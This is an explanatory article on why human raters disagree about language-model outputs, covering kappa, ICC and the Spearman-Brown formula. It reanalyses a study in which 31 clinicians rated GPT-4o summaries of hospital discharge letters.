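# Why raters disagree about the same language-model output: unclear prompts, differing interpretations and interrater agreement

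## How do people rate a model's output, and how is their agreement measured?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. People use LLMs to summarize documents, answer questions and draft letters. Most of these tasks have no single correct answer, because ten good summaries of one report may share hardly a sentence, so researchers often ask people to judge the output. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analyzed 3,334 papers on natural language generation (NLG) from 2020 to 2025. Of the papers from 2025, 43% used human raters and 46% used an LLM judge, a language model that rates the output.

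Interrater agreement is the degree to which raters, working separately, give the same judgment of the same thing. It matters because a rating is of little use if it depends mainly on who read the text. When two careful people read the same text and only one finds it complete, the text alone cannot explain the difference. The wording of the instructions, including the prompt, may explain it.

### From prompt to rating

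In every evaluation of this kind, a model produces an output from a prompt, and a rater uses a criterion to give that output a rating. In an invented example, a town official gives a model the minutes of a council meeting with the prompt "Summarize these minutes and list the decisions." The council had approved a budget, a bus route and a building permit, and had voted to put off a parking fee until spring. The model outputs a short summary that lists the budget, the bus route and the permit.

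Two raters, Anna and Ben, now receive the minutes, the prompt and the summary. They also receive a rating criterion, which is the question or rule given to the raters rather than the model. In this case, it is "Is the summary complete? Yes or no." Anna answers yes, but Ben answers no because he counts a vote to postpone as a decision too.

Two raters can both read a summary correctly and still disagree about what the prompt asked for, because the model uses the prompt to produce the output and the raters use it to judge that output. In some studies, raters can view the prompt as they work. Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, had 31 clinicians judge summaries of hospital discharge letters and let them view the prompt while they checked whether the layout followed it.

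Even if the official clarifies the prompt to say "list every motion that passed, including motions to postpone," raters can still interpret the word "complete" in the criterion in two ways. It can mean that the summary includes everything the prompt asked for, or that it includes everything important in the minutes, such as a long quarrel over the budget that led to no motion.

Published criteria can also make conflicting demands. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) asked several models to answer questions about climate change in a paragraph of three or four sentences, and had three people rate each answer. To be complete, an answer should address all aspects of the question and reflect the depth and breadth of the relevant science. Four sentences may well cover every part of a question, but they can hardly reflect the breadth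 of climate science, and the researchers note that completeness may be difficult to achieve at that length.

The scale can also be unclear. If the only answers are "yes" and "no," each rater has to decide alone whether the summary is incomplete when it leaves out only a permit for a garden shed. This is vagueness, because there is no cut-off for how much may be missing, whereas "decisions" was ambiguous because it had two distinct readings. With a longer scale, someone still has to decide where "good" ends and "very good" begins. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, groups the formulation of the task, the guidelines and the scale as "task factors," separately from the qualities of the text and of the raters.

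Tracing a disagreement afterwards requires the exact wording of all these parts. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how a human evaluation was run, has separate fields for the name of the criterion as raters see it, the definition they receive, the possible values of the scale and the question word for word.

The basic unit of rating is the item, which is one rating question about one output. "Is the summary complete?" is one item for the council summary, and "Is it free of errors?" is another. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) break an item down into an output, the instructions for rating it and a set of possible answers. An overall score, by contrast, is a single rating of an output as a whole. The clinicians in the study by Deschepper and colleagues answered dozens of yes-or-no items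 about each summary, such as whether it included a section that the prompt had requested, and then gave it one overall score on a four-step scale from "very bad" to "very good."

### Counting matches

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of judgments that match. If Anna and Ben rate ten summaries and give the same answer for eight, their percent agreement is 80%. McHugh, in a guide to interrater reliability for health researchers, recommends putting the ratings in a grid with a column for each rater, because the grid also shows whether the mismatches mostly involve one question or one rater.

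With more than two raters, the percentage of agreement depends on how it is calculated. Suppose five people rate the council summary, and three say yes and two say no. Then 60% of the raters agree with the majority. But five people form ten pairs, and only four of those pairs match (three pairs of yes and one pair of no), so pairwise agreement is 40%. A reader who sees a percentage in a paper has to check which of these it is.

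A known weakness of percent agreement is that raters who answer at random will still match some of the time. *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (Hallgren, 2012) shows that two raters who each say yes at random in half of all cases will agree on 50% of them, while two who each say yes at random in only 10% of cases will agree on 82%. In the second example, both say no in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both say yes in 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

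The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to take this part out. His concern, as McHugh recounts it, was that raters who do not know the answer may guess, and that some of the guesses will coincide. The formula is:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the percent agreement, written as a number from 0 to 1. "Expected" is the agreement the two raters would reach if each kept their own proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. The top of the fraction is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the bottom is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is therefore 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

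Hallgren works the formula on an invented table in which two raters check 100 people for depression. With the same counts, and summaries in place of people, the table looks like this:

| | Anna: complete | Anna: not complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben: complete** | 37 | 8 | 45 |
| **Ben: not complete** | 13 | 42 | 55 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Anna and Ben match on 37 + 42 = 79 summaries, so the observed agreement is 0.79. Anna says "complete" 50% of the time and Ben 45% of the time. By chance, both would say "complete" in 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of cases and "not complete" in 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, so the expected agreement is 0.225 + 0.275 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.79 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.58, which means Anna and Ben achieved 58% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

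The expected figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Nobody observes how often raters guess, and McHugh objects that the formula treats them as if they had guessed on every item. The figure also changes with prevalence (how unevenly the answers are distributed), so kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. McHugh advises researchers to calculate both percent agreement and kappa, which seems sensible because each can mislead in a different direction.

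Cohen's kappa works only for two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to any number of raters, using the share of rater pairs that agree on each item. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures, that Krippendorff's alpha starts from the amount of disagreement and also handles missing ratings and several kinds of scale, from plain categories to numbers.

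### Scores on a scale

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally. That is the only sensible choice for yes-or-no items, but on a four-point overall score it means that a disagreement between "good" and "very good" counts as much as one between "very bad" and "very good." Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. For numerical scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which also takes the size of a disagreement into account.

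The ICC is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. Variance measures spread and is roughly the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The ICC is based on the idea that each score is a true value plus some error. If the ICC is 0.80, 80% of the variance reflects true differences between the outputs, and the other 20% is error, including differences between raters.

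*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates this with invented measurements of how far six people can bend a joint of the lower spine. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the measurement errors a variance of 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43. In a real study the true values are unknown, so researchers estimate their variance from how much the raters' scores rise and fall together from one output to the next.

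Because the ICC is a ratio, it depends on the outputs as well as the raters. It tends to be low when a set of summaries are all about equally good, because there is little true difference between them. The ICC can describe the reliability of either a single rater's scores or a panel's mean scores, and it is generally higher for the panel.

A researcher also has to decide what counts as agreement. Raters agree, in the narrow sense, when they give the same score. They are consistent when they rank the outputs in the same order, even if one of them always scores higher. Koo and Li define absolute agreement as the extent to which one rater's score y equals the other's score x, while consistency allows for a constant gap, y = x + c.

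A strict rater and a lenient rater might score the same five summaries on a scale from 1 to 8. If the strict rater gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the lenient rater gives them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, they never give a summary the same score, so their percent agreement is zero. But they put the summaries in the same order with the same distances between them, so the ICC for consistency is 1. The ICC for absolute agreement counts the constant three-point gap as error. The variance between summaries is 2.5 and the variance between raters is 4.5, so this ICC is 2.5 / (2.5 + 4.5), or about 0.36, for a single rater.

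Which number to use depends on the purpose, according to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a paper on how people score photographs of faces. Consistency is enough for picking out the highest and lowest few, but a fixed cut-off calls for absolute agreement. Of the five summaries, both raters score the same one highest, so either rater's scores will identify the best. But if the pass mark is 5 points, the strict rater passes one summary and the lenient rater passes four.

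It can be useful to calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC) for both consistency and absolute agreement. According to *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019), a larger ICC for consistency than for absolute agreement indicates a systematic bias between raters. The comparison does not identify the source of that bias. A rater may give higher scores because they are generally lenient or because they thought the prompt asked for less.

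### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. The best-known labels for kappa come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977): poor below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and used them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had diagnosed the same patients for multiple sclerosis.

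Anna and Ben's kappa of 0.58 is "moderate" on the scale of Landis and Koch, but McHugh regards any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. Klaus Krippendorff, after whom the alpha coefficient is named, suggested discounting conclusions that rest on values below 0.67. Hallgren notes that researchers often keep such data, and that Krippendorff expected the acceptable level to vary with the method and the research question.

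Scales for interpreting the ICC also differ. A value of 0.76 is "excellent" by the cut-offs Hallgren uses but only "good" by those of Koo and Li, who note that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability.

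## What happened when 31 clinicians rated the same summaries of discharge letters?

When a patient leaves the hospital, a doctor writes a discharge letter for the general practitioner (GP) and anyone else who takes over the care. These letters are often long, and readers struggle to find the medication changes and follow-up advice in them. FRAIT (Framework and Implementation of AI Tools), a Belgian project run from Ghent University Hospital, set out to summarize them with an LLM. In a study from this project, published in May 2026, Deschepper and colleagues had 31 people rate the same 30 summaries. When they looked into the summary section on which raters agreed least, they found a fault in their own prompt.

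### Where the prompt came from

Clinicians supplied the content of the prompt. In a companion paper from March 2026, *Tailoring Discharge Summaries to Health Care Providers' Needs*, Deschepper, Rogge and colleagues describe an October 2024 workshop where 26 health care providers wrote down what their ideal summary would look like. The organizers told them that personal preference counted and that they did not need to reach a consensus. The groups produced 170 ideas, including 40 about structure and layout and 21 about medication.

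Two researchers split these ideas into small units and turned them into a 110-item questionnaire, which 33 people answered. They also wrote a line of prompt text for each possible answer, so a script could convert any completed questionnaire into a personal prompt. FRAIT lists individualized prompts as its first aim, but the researchers used a single prompt for the rating study so that everyone would judge the same summaries. For this generic prompt, they took the most frequent answer to each question. Where people could tick several options, they included any option that appeared in at least a third of the answers. The prompt could therefore include instructions that most respondents had not asked for.

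GPs and specialists wanted different content. GPs more often asked for changed medication (by 15 percentage points), new medication (14 points) and how long a patient should take a drug (12 points). Specialists more often asked for interventions during the stay (25 points) and laboratory results (13 points). With only 33 questionnaires, a few different answers would close most of these gaps, and the researchers did not test them statistically.

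Finally, the developers fitted the prompt into CO-STAR, a template that covers context, objective, style, tone, audience and response. According to Deschepper and colleagues, the most important change in this step was clarifying the definitions of key terms. The raters later disagreed even though the developers had worked carefully, consulting users at length and trying to define the terms precisely.

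### Letters, raters and questions

One physician wrote the 30 Dutch letters by altering the records of deceased patients. The physician removed identifying details, shifted dates and changed some clinical facts, such as laboratory values or the side of the body affected. A senior physician checked that the treatments still made sense. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then summarized the letters at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

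The researchers recruited 33 clinicians from three hospitals and two GP associations. Two dropped out, one because of login problems and one for lack of time. The remaining 31 (16 hospital specialists, 13 GPs and two other health professionals) each rated all 30 summaries in May and June 2025.

For every summary, a rater had 96 questions to answer:

- 61 yes-or-no questions about layout, such as whether a list stayed within its maximum number of bullet points. Raters had to apply the prompt strictly here.
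- 33 yes-or-no questions about content. After a "no," the rater had to give a reason: missing information, irrelevant details or a hallucination, which the study defined as information not present in the original letter.
- One overall score on the four-step scale. It had no neutral midpoint, because the researchers wanted a clear judgment.
- One open question for comments.

The 94 yes-or-no questions about 30 summaries make 2,820 items, and 31 raters make that about 87,000 judgments.

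Deschepper and colleagues made these questions by breaking the prompt into small components, as they had said they would in the companion paper. One content question begins "Show the Admission Date. Is the content correct?" The first sentence is worded as an instruction to the model, and the second is addressed to the rater. This method makes sure that raters check each instruction, but it also makes any unclear instruction part of the rating criterion.

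The reasons for a "no" also depend on the prompt. Raters were supposed to judge content against the letter, but "irrelevant details" included information that was in the letter but that nobody had requested. To apply that rule, a rater first has to decide what the prompt calls for.

To prepare, the raters received a manual with screenshots and sample questions, an online demonstration with a recording, and a question session, after which the researchers sent everyone answers to frequent questions. Raters could also get help by phone and email during working hours. Clinicians had helped design the rating tool at a separate workshop. Most of this preparation concerned how to use the tool. Deschepper and colleagues describe no round in which the raters scored the same practice summaries and compared their answers, which would probably have revealed differences in how they read the instructions.

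### What the raters answered

Raters answered "yes" to 88% of the layout questions and 78% of the content questions. Nearly 70% of the overall scores were "good" or "very good."

Deschepper and colleagues called the 78% "content accuracy" in the abstract they submitted in December 2025, but a "positive response rate" in the published abstract. The second name seems better to us in principle.

If 16 raters find a medication list correct and 15 do not, 52% of the answers are "yes," but that does not mean the list is 52% accurate.

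In a regression, a rise of ten percentage points in "yes" answers about content was associated with roughly double the odds of a higher overall score, while answers about layout made no detectable difference. The rater's profession also made no detectable difference, but with 31 raters the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real gap between GPs and specialists.

The content results differ a good deal between sections of the summary. The table's first four columns give the percentage of answers, and the last gives the median consensus among raters.

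| Section | Yes | Missing | Irrelevant | Hallucination | Median consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 72.8 | 3.4 | 20.1 | 3.8 | 82.3 |
| Medical history | 83.7 | 12.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 91.9 |
| Investigations | 74.1 | 22.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 80.6 |
| Hospital course | 81.1 | 12.8 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 88.7 |
| Medication | 67.8 | 18.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 69.4 |
| Follow-up | 80.0 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 87.1 |
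| Conclusion | 68.4 | 25.9 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 82.3 |

### How far they agreed

Consensus here appears to mean the share of raters on the majority side of an item. The median was 96.8% for layout (30 of 31 raters) and 83.9% for content (26 of 31). The lowest possible value on this measure is 52%, a split of 16 to 15, so the 69.4% for medication content, or about 21 raters against 10, is closer to an even split than it looks.

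A poor summary does not by itself make raters disagree. Raters answered "yes" about equally often for the medication section and the conclusion (68%), so by that measure the summaries did equally badly on both, but consensus was 13 points higher for the conclusion. When something was wrong with a conclusion, raters tended to agree that there was a problem, whereas in the medication section they more often split over the same item.

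Agreement looks weaker in the coefficients than in the percentages. Across the 465 pairs of raters, the median kappa was 0.36, with a range from 0.07 to 0.56. Deschepper and colleagues call this "moderate" in their abstract and "generally low" in their results. On the Landis and Koch scale, the median is "fair" and even the highest value is only "moderate." One rater agreed noticeably less with the others, and the researchers suspect this was partly because that person started and finished the work late. Leaving this rater out did not significantly change the ICC.

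Fleiss' kappa for the content questions was 0.221. This calculation treated different reasons for a "no" as different answers, so two raters who both answered "no" counted as disagreeing if one called the information missing and the other called it irrelevant.

The ICC, by contrast, was 0.945 for all the yes-or-no items together, 0.961 for layout, 0.908 for content and 0.776 (95% confidence interval 0.649 to 0.875) for the overall score. The 0.945 is a pooled coefficient computed over thousands of separate items, but the abstract presents it as a sign of strong consistency "at the global level," which a reader could easily take to mean the overall score. The main text does not state whether the ICCs describe a single rater or the mean of all 31, which matters a great deal with so many raters.

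Deschepper and colleagues attribute part of the gap between kappa and the ICC to prevalence. Raters answered "yes" to nearly all the layout questions, which the researchers think lowered kappa and inflated the ICC. They conclude that the clinicians shared an overall impression of the summaries but interpreted individual items differently.

### "Temporary medication" and vitamin D

The prompt included the instruction "show temporary medication." When the researchers examined the medication section more closely, they found that raters had interpreted this instruction differently, which lowered consensus even where the model's output was not incorrect. They do not describe the interpretations, but "temporary medication" could mean drugs that the patient received only during the hospital stay, or drugs that the patient should take for a limited time after going home.

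Suppose a letter reports that a patient with pneumonia received an antibiotic by drip for three days and went home with tablets for another five. Under "temporary medication," the summary lists only the tablets. A rater thinking of treatment after discharge sees that the tablets and dose match the letter and answers "yes." Another rater, thinking of treatment in the hospital, notices that the drip isn't listed and answers "no," giving missing information as the reason.

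Both raters have read the letter and the summary correctly. Adding the drip to the list would not end the disagreement, because the first rater could then object that it is irrelevant. GPT-4o's 78% on content may be a poor guide to current models, but raters would have the same disagreement over a newer model's summary, because the instruction could still be read in two ways.

Raters disagreed about vitamin D because the letter listed it among the patient's drugs on admission but not in the discharge medication. GPT-4o included it in the summary and labeled it "unchanged." Some raters called this a hallucination because the letter did not list the drug at discharge. A rater who assumes that patients continue a drug unless someone stops it could accept the label.

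The study's definition of a hallucination does not settle the dispute, because it gives no rule for inferences. The original letter mentions vitamin D but not its status at discharge. The prompt is also less clearly at fault here. A prompt with instructions for handling a drug missing from the discharge list might have prevented the dispute, but so might a complete letter.

This example affects how to interpret the 7.8% hallucination rate for medication, the highest of any section. On review, most of these cases concerned whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed, not the drug itself. These errors could still cause harm, since a GP who reads "unchanged" may well let the patient continue as before. Deschepper and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on such medication summaries without a human check.

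### How much of the disagreement came from the prompt?

Deschepper and colleagues argue that both the model's output and the clarity of the prompt affected how much raters agreed about the medication section. They recommend clearer prompts that fit the clinical context, standardized rating criteria, and automated checks for omissions and medication errors.

The "temporary medication" example makes it plausible that wording contributed to the disagreement, but the study does not show how much. The researchers found the link afterwards, in the one section they singled out for low agreement, and they do not report how many disagreements they traced to unclear instructions. Raters may also have read instructions in other sections differently. The raters' own explanations would have been the best evidence, since the tool required them to mark the error behind each "no," but many did not follow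 the marking instructions, and the researchers judged the notes too inconsistent to analyze.

The disagreement may have had other causes. Medication is clinically complex, and a list of drugs with doses and changes gives raters more to check than an admission date does. Personal preference may also have mattered. Participants in the project had earlier developed their own prompts, and a specialist who had asked for one kind of summary was judging another, built from the most popular answers. Deschepper and colleagues acknowledge that GPs and hospital physicians may have interpreted medication details differently, but their tables do not show agreement separately for the two groups.

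A direct test would have the same clinicians rate summaries of the same letters made with a reworded prompt. The study used only one prompt, so it doesn't include this comparison. Deschepper and colleagues held follow-up workshops to refine the prompt and remove ambiguous wording, but they don't report agreement figures from before and after, and no later publication from the project seems to provide them. Other teams could attempt the test, but the letters are not public, and requests for access go to a committee at Ghent University Hospital.

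## How can agreement be low on single items and high overall?

The Ghent clinicians' yes-or-no answers produced a median kappa of 0.36 and an ICC of 0.945. Deschepper and colleagues attribute the gap partly to lopsided answers, but most of it probably arises because the kappa compares two individual clinicians, whereas the ICC seems to describe the mean of all 31. The ICC for a single clinician also comes to 0.36.

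The 0.945 is a pooled coefficient for the yes-or-no items. On the overall score, individual clinicians seem to have agreed very little.

### The mean of many raters

A mean of many unreliable ratings can be very reliable, because the raters' errors partly cancel out. Let T be the variance of the true differences between outputs and E the variance of one rater's errors. The reliability of a single rater, r, is then:

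r = T / (T + E)

The mean of k raters reflects the same true differences, but if the raters err independently, its error variance is only E / k. The reliability of the mean, R, is:

R = T / (T + E / k)

Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives k·T / (k·T + E). Dividing both by T + E turns T into r and E into 1 − r, which leaves:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. In Koo and Li's invented spine measurements, T was 9.6 and E was 12.8, so one measurement had a reliability of 0.43. Averaging four such measurements reduces the error variance to 3.2 and raises the reliability to 0.75.

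The formula also works backwards, from the reliability of a panel to that of one member:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)·R)

For the Ghent panel, this is 0.945 / (31 − 30 × 0.945) = 0.945 / 2.65, or 0.36. The table applies the same calculation to the other ICCs, then uses the original formula to estimate the ICC for a panel of three.

| Ratings | 31 clinicians (published) | One clinician | Three clinicians |
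|---|---|---|---|
| All yes-or-no items | 0.945 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Layout items | 0.961 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Content items | 0.908 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Medication content | 0.825 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Overall score | 0.776 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Deschepper and colleagues published only the first column of figures. The other two can be calculated from it if those ICCs describe the mean of the panel. Users of ICC software must choose between an ICC for a single rater and one for the panel mean. *Krippendorff’s Alpha*, an online tutorial for the statistics program R, lists these settings as "single" and "average." Some papers report which they used. For example, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, label theirs "ICC(A,1)," where A stands for absolute agreement and 1 for a single rater. The main text of the Ghent paper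 has no such label, but its other figures leave little doubt that its ICCs describe the panel mean.

With yes-or-no answers, kappa and the single-rater ICC are almost equal. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the ICC is 1 minus the ratio of error variance to total variance. If "yes" counts as 1, "no" counts as 0, and p is the share of "yes" answers, the total variance is p(1 − p), which is half the expected disagreement, 2p(1 − p). The error variance is also half the observed disagreement, so the two ratios are the same. Small differences between kappa and the ICC remain because Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own share of "yes" answers, and because an ICC for consistency ignores constant differences in strictness between raters.

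If 0.945 were the single-rater value, pairs of clinicians would have kappas near 0.945, but the highest kappa among the 465 pairs was 0.56. The content items allow a closer check, because Deschepper and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.240 (95% confidence interval 0.223 to 0.257) for "yes" against all other answers. The content ICC, converted to one rater, is also 0.24 (0.22 to 0.26).

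The researchers published no kappa for the overall score, so the 0.10 depends on the assumption that they used the same form of ICC throughout. If they did, only about a tenth of the variance in one clinician's overall scores reflects real differences between the summaries (the converted confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.18). The panel's mean scores could still separate better summaries from worse ones fairly well, but it is hard to say that individual clinicians agreed on which were better.

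The summaries may have differed too little in quality for even careful raters to tell them apart consistently. One model wrote all 30 from one prompt, and nearly 70% of the scores were "good" or "very good." The raters could agree that the summaries were generally good and still disagree about which ones were best.

Which column of the table matters depends on how people will use the ratings. The first column applies to a hospital that uses the panel's percentages to find which sections of the summaries cause trouble. For a GP checking a medication list alone, the figure for one clinician applies. Deschepper and colleagues describe the reliability for medication content as lower than elsewhere "but still substantial," which is true of 31 clinicians together but not of one.

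A larger panel also does not clarify an unclear instruction. With an average ICC of 0.945, a second panel of 31 similar clinicians would probably give nearly the same percentage of "yes" answers to each item. If 20 of the first panel read "temporary medication" one way and 11 read it the other way, the second panel would probably split in about the same proportion. The percentage would be reliable, but it would not show which reading the prompt writers intended.

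Averaging has a similar effect in other studies. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the readability ratings that nine computer science students had given to 124 pieces of Java code. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level, was 0.23 among the students. It rose to 0.40 when the researchers compared each student with the median of the other eight. The ratings were the same in both calculations, but the median of eight ratings is steadier than a single student's rating.

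### Lopsided answers

Prevalence can lower kappa. Suppose Anna and Ben each judge whether 100 council summaries are complete, first for a mixed set and then for one in which almost every summary is good.

| | Mixed set | Mostly good set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "complete" | 45 | 90 |
| Both say "not complete" | 45 | 0 |
| Only Anna says "complete" | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben says "complete" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
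| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the mostly good set, Anna and Ben each say "complete" 95% of the time. By chance, both would say "complete" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and "not complete" in another 0.25%, for a total of 90.5%. Their actual agreement is 90%, slightly below chance, so kappa is slightly negative.

Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. The kappa is informative, though it seems unfair to two people who agreed on 90 summaries. Anna and Ben each marked five summaries as incomplete but never picked the same one, so there is no evidence that they can recognize an incomplete summary. A fairer test would need more incomplete summaries.

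Zhong and colleagues had this problem when two vascular surgeons judged 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions, such as whether to stop aspirin before surgery. The surgeons scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it followed clinical guidelines. They gave the same score to 98.2% of the answers, but the weighted kappa was only 0.491, with a confidence interval from just below 0 to 1.

The published summary figures fit a table in which both surgeons gave the top score to 107 answers, both gave a lower score to one, and they disagreed on two. If both had given the top score to the one answer they marked down, percent agreement would still be 98.2%, but kappa would fall to about −0.01. Zhong and colleagues report both percent agreement and kappa, and warn that the scores were highly imbalanced.

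Raters can also agree less often but have a higher kappa. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), three management experts classified 15 business tasks to check the researchers' own labels. They agreed on 82.2% of paired judgments, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.731. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 34% agreement, compared with about 96% for the surgeons.

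For yes-or-no answers, kappa and the single-rater ICC are nearly equal, so they can hardly move in opposite directions. It is therefore doubtful that the lopsided layout answers also inflated the ICC. Deschepper and colleagues think they did, because the ICC depends on variance between items and not on the balance of the answers.

For every section, they report a prevalence index, the absolute difference between an item's shares of "yes" and "no" answers. It is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous answer. The layout of the conclusion had the most lopsided answers in the study, with 97.8% "yes" and a mean index of 0.956, but it had the lowest ICC, 0.654. If lopsided answers inflated the ICC, this part should have had one of the highest values.

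The mean and standard deviation of the index can also be used to estimate how often two clinicians matched, which the paper does not report.

| Conclusion section | "Yes" answers | Pairs that match | Expected by chance | ICC, 31 clinicians | ICC, one clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 97.8% | 95.9% | 95.7% | 0.654 | 0.06 |
| Content | 68.4% | 69.8% | 56.8% | 0.931 | 0.30 |

Pairs of clinicians agreed far more often on layout than on content, but their agreement on layout was hardly higher than chance would predict. Chance explains less of their agreement on content. A low coefficient for the layout of the conclusion is therefore not evidence that its instructions were unclear.

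Layout still has a higher overall ICC than content (0.961 against 0.908), even though its answers were more lopsided. This is probably because clinicians agreed about which layout items had failed. In the medical history section, 83.8% of layout answers were "yes" and 16.2% "no," a difference of 0.676. If a majority had said "yes" to every item, the mean prevalence index would also be 0.676. The actual index was 0.864, which is possible only if a majority said "no" to at least 9% of the items. This section has the highest layout ICC, 0.977.

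The same comparison gives 0.956 both times for the conclusion, so there can have been almost no layout item that most clinicians rejected. Deschepper and colleagues are right that the ICC depends on variance between items, but that variance comes from items on which raters agree that something is wrong, which are fewer when nearly every answer is "yes."

### Easy and hard items together

The conclusion section's ICC is 0.931 for content and 0.654 for layout, but 0.953 for both together. One would expect the combined value to lie between the other two.

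Suppose Anna and Ben answer 20 questions about whether headings are present and 20 about whether the text is complete. Every heading is present, and both answer "yes" all 20 times. They answer the completeness questions at random, and both say "yes" five times, both say "no" five times, and they disagree ten times. Their kappa for completeness is 0. Kappa is undefined for the headings because chance agreement is already 100%.

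They give the same answer to 30 of the 40 questions, or 75%. Each says "yes" to 30 questions, so the expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33. The pooled kappa is well above 0 only because both say "yes" more often about headings than about completeness.

Averaging across raters makes this much worse. If 31 raters all approve every heading and answer at random on completeness, the single-rater ICC is again 0.33, but the Spearman–Brown formula raises it to 0.94 for the panel, almost exactly the pooled ICC from Ghent. A pooled value of 0.94 therefore cannot by itself rule out random answers on half the questions. The Ghent clinicians were clearly not answering at random, since the content items on their own have an ICC of 0.908.

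The ICC is the share of total variance that lies between items, so it rises when a researcher pools two groups of items with different success rates. The gap between the groups adds to the variance between items. In the conclusion section, "yes" answers were 29 percentage points more common for layout items than for content items. If the section has equal numbers of each, this gap accounts for about 40% of the variance between items, and the single-rater ICC for the pooled set should be about 0.39. The published ICC of 0.953 converts to a single-rater value of 0.40.

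Pooling can also produce a value between those of the two parts. In the medication section, where the gap was only 15 points, the combined ICC was 0.919, compared with 0.825 for content and 0.938 for layout. The layout items make this section look more reliable than its content was.

The study's pooled coefficient combines 61 layout questions with 33 content questions, so it partly measures whether clinicians agreed that, for example, a heading is more often right than a list of drugs. The overall score comes closer to measuring whether they could tell a good summary from a bad one, because it compares only the 30 summaries.

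### Contested items behind a good coefficient

A pooled coefficient also gives no indication of whether disagreement is spread thinly over all items or concentrated in a few. He and colleagues examined this by sorting items according to how closely their raters agreed. Besides the readability ratings, they used two other sets of human ratings from software engineering:

- 1,163 code summaries, which describe in plain language what a piece of code does. Three people rated each one from 1 to 5 for content, conciseness and fluency.
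- 400 commit messages, the short notes with which programmers record a change to their code. Six people rated each one from 0 to 4 for how well it explained what had changed and why.

A code summary counted as high consensus if all three raters gave the same score, partial if two did, and low if all three differed. For commit messages, consensus was high if the highest and lowest scores were the same, partial if they were one point apart, and low if they were at least two points apart. Nine people rated readability, and nine people rarely agree completely, so an item counted as high consensus if at least five of them matched the median. The table shows alpha for each group, with the group's share of the items in brackets.

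| Judgment | All items | High consensus | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summary: content | 0.75 | 1.00 (42%) | 0.54 (50%) | 0.01 (8%) |
| Code summary: conciseness | 0.52 | 1.00 (54%) | 0.13 (42%) | −0.23 (4%) |
| Code summary: fluency | 0.50 | 1.00 (39%) | 0.27 (53%) | −0.21 (8%) |
| Commit message: what | 0.57 | 1.00 (9%) | 0.76 (47%) | 0.24 (45%) |
| Commit message: why | 0.69 | 1.00 (21%) | 0.83 (29%) | 0.40 (50%) |
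| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.35 (48%) | 0.12 (45%) | −0.02 (7%) |

The commit messages are the most striking case. Their alpha for "why" is 0.69, above Krippendorff's suggested minimum of 0.67, yet for half of the messages at least two of the six raters were two or more points apart on a five-step scale. Code summaries have a similar alpha for content, 0.75, but only 8% of them are in the low group.

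The group sizes are more informative than the alphas within the groups. He and colleagues warn that selecting items because raters disagreed about them automatically lowers the measured agreement. An alpha near zero in the low group is therefore partly a result of the sorting, and the alpha of 1.00 in most of the high groups is true by definition.

They tested how strong this effect is by setting aside one of the three people who had rated each code summary, and counting a summary as contested if the other two disagreed about its content. On the contested summaries, alpha between the third person and the median of the other two was higher than alpha between those two, by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. The third person had no special skill, and the gap arose because the sorting had not used their score.

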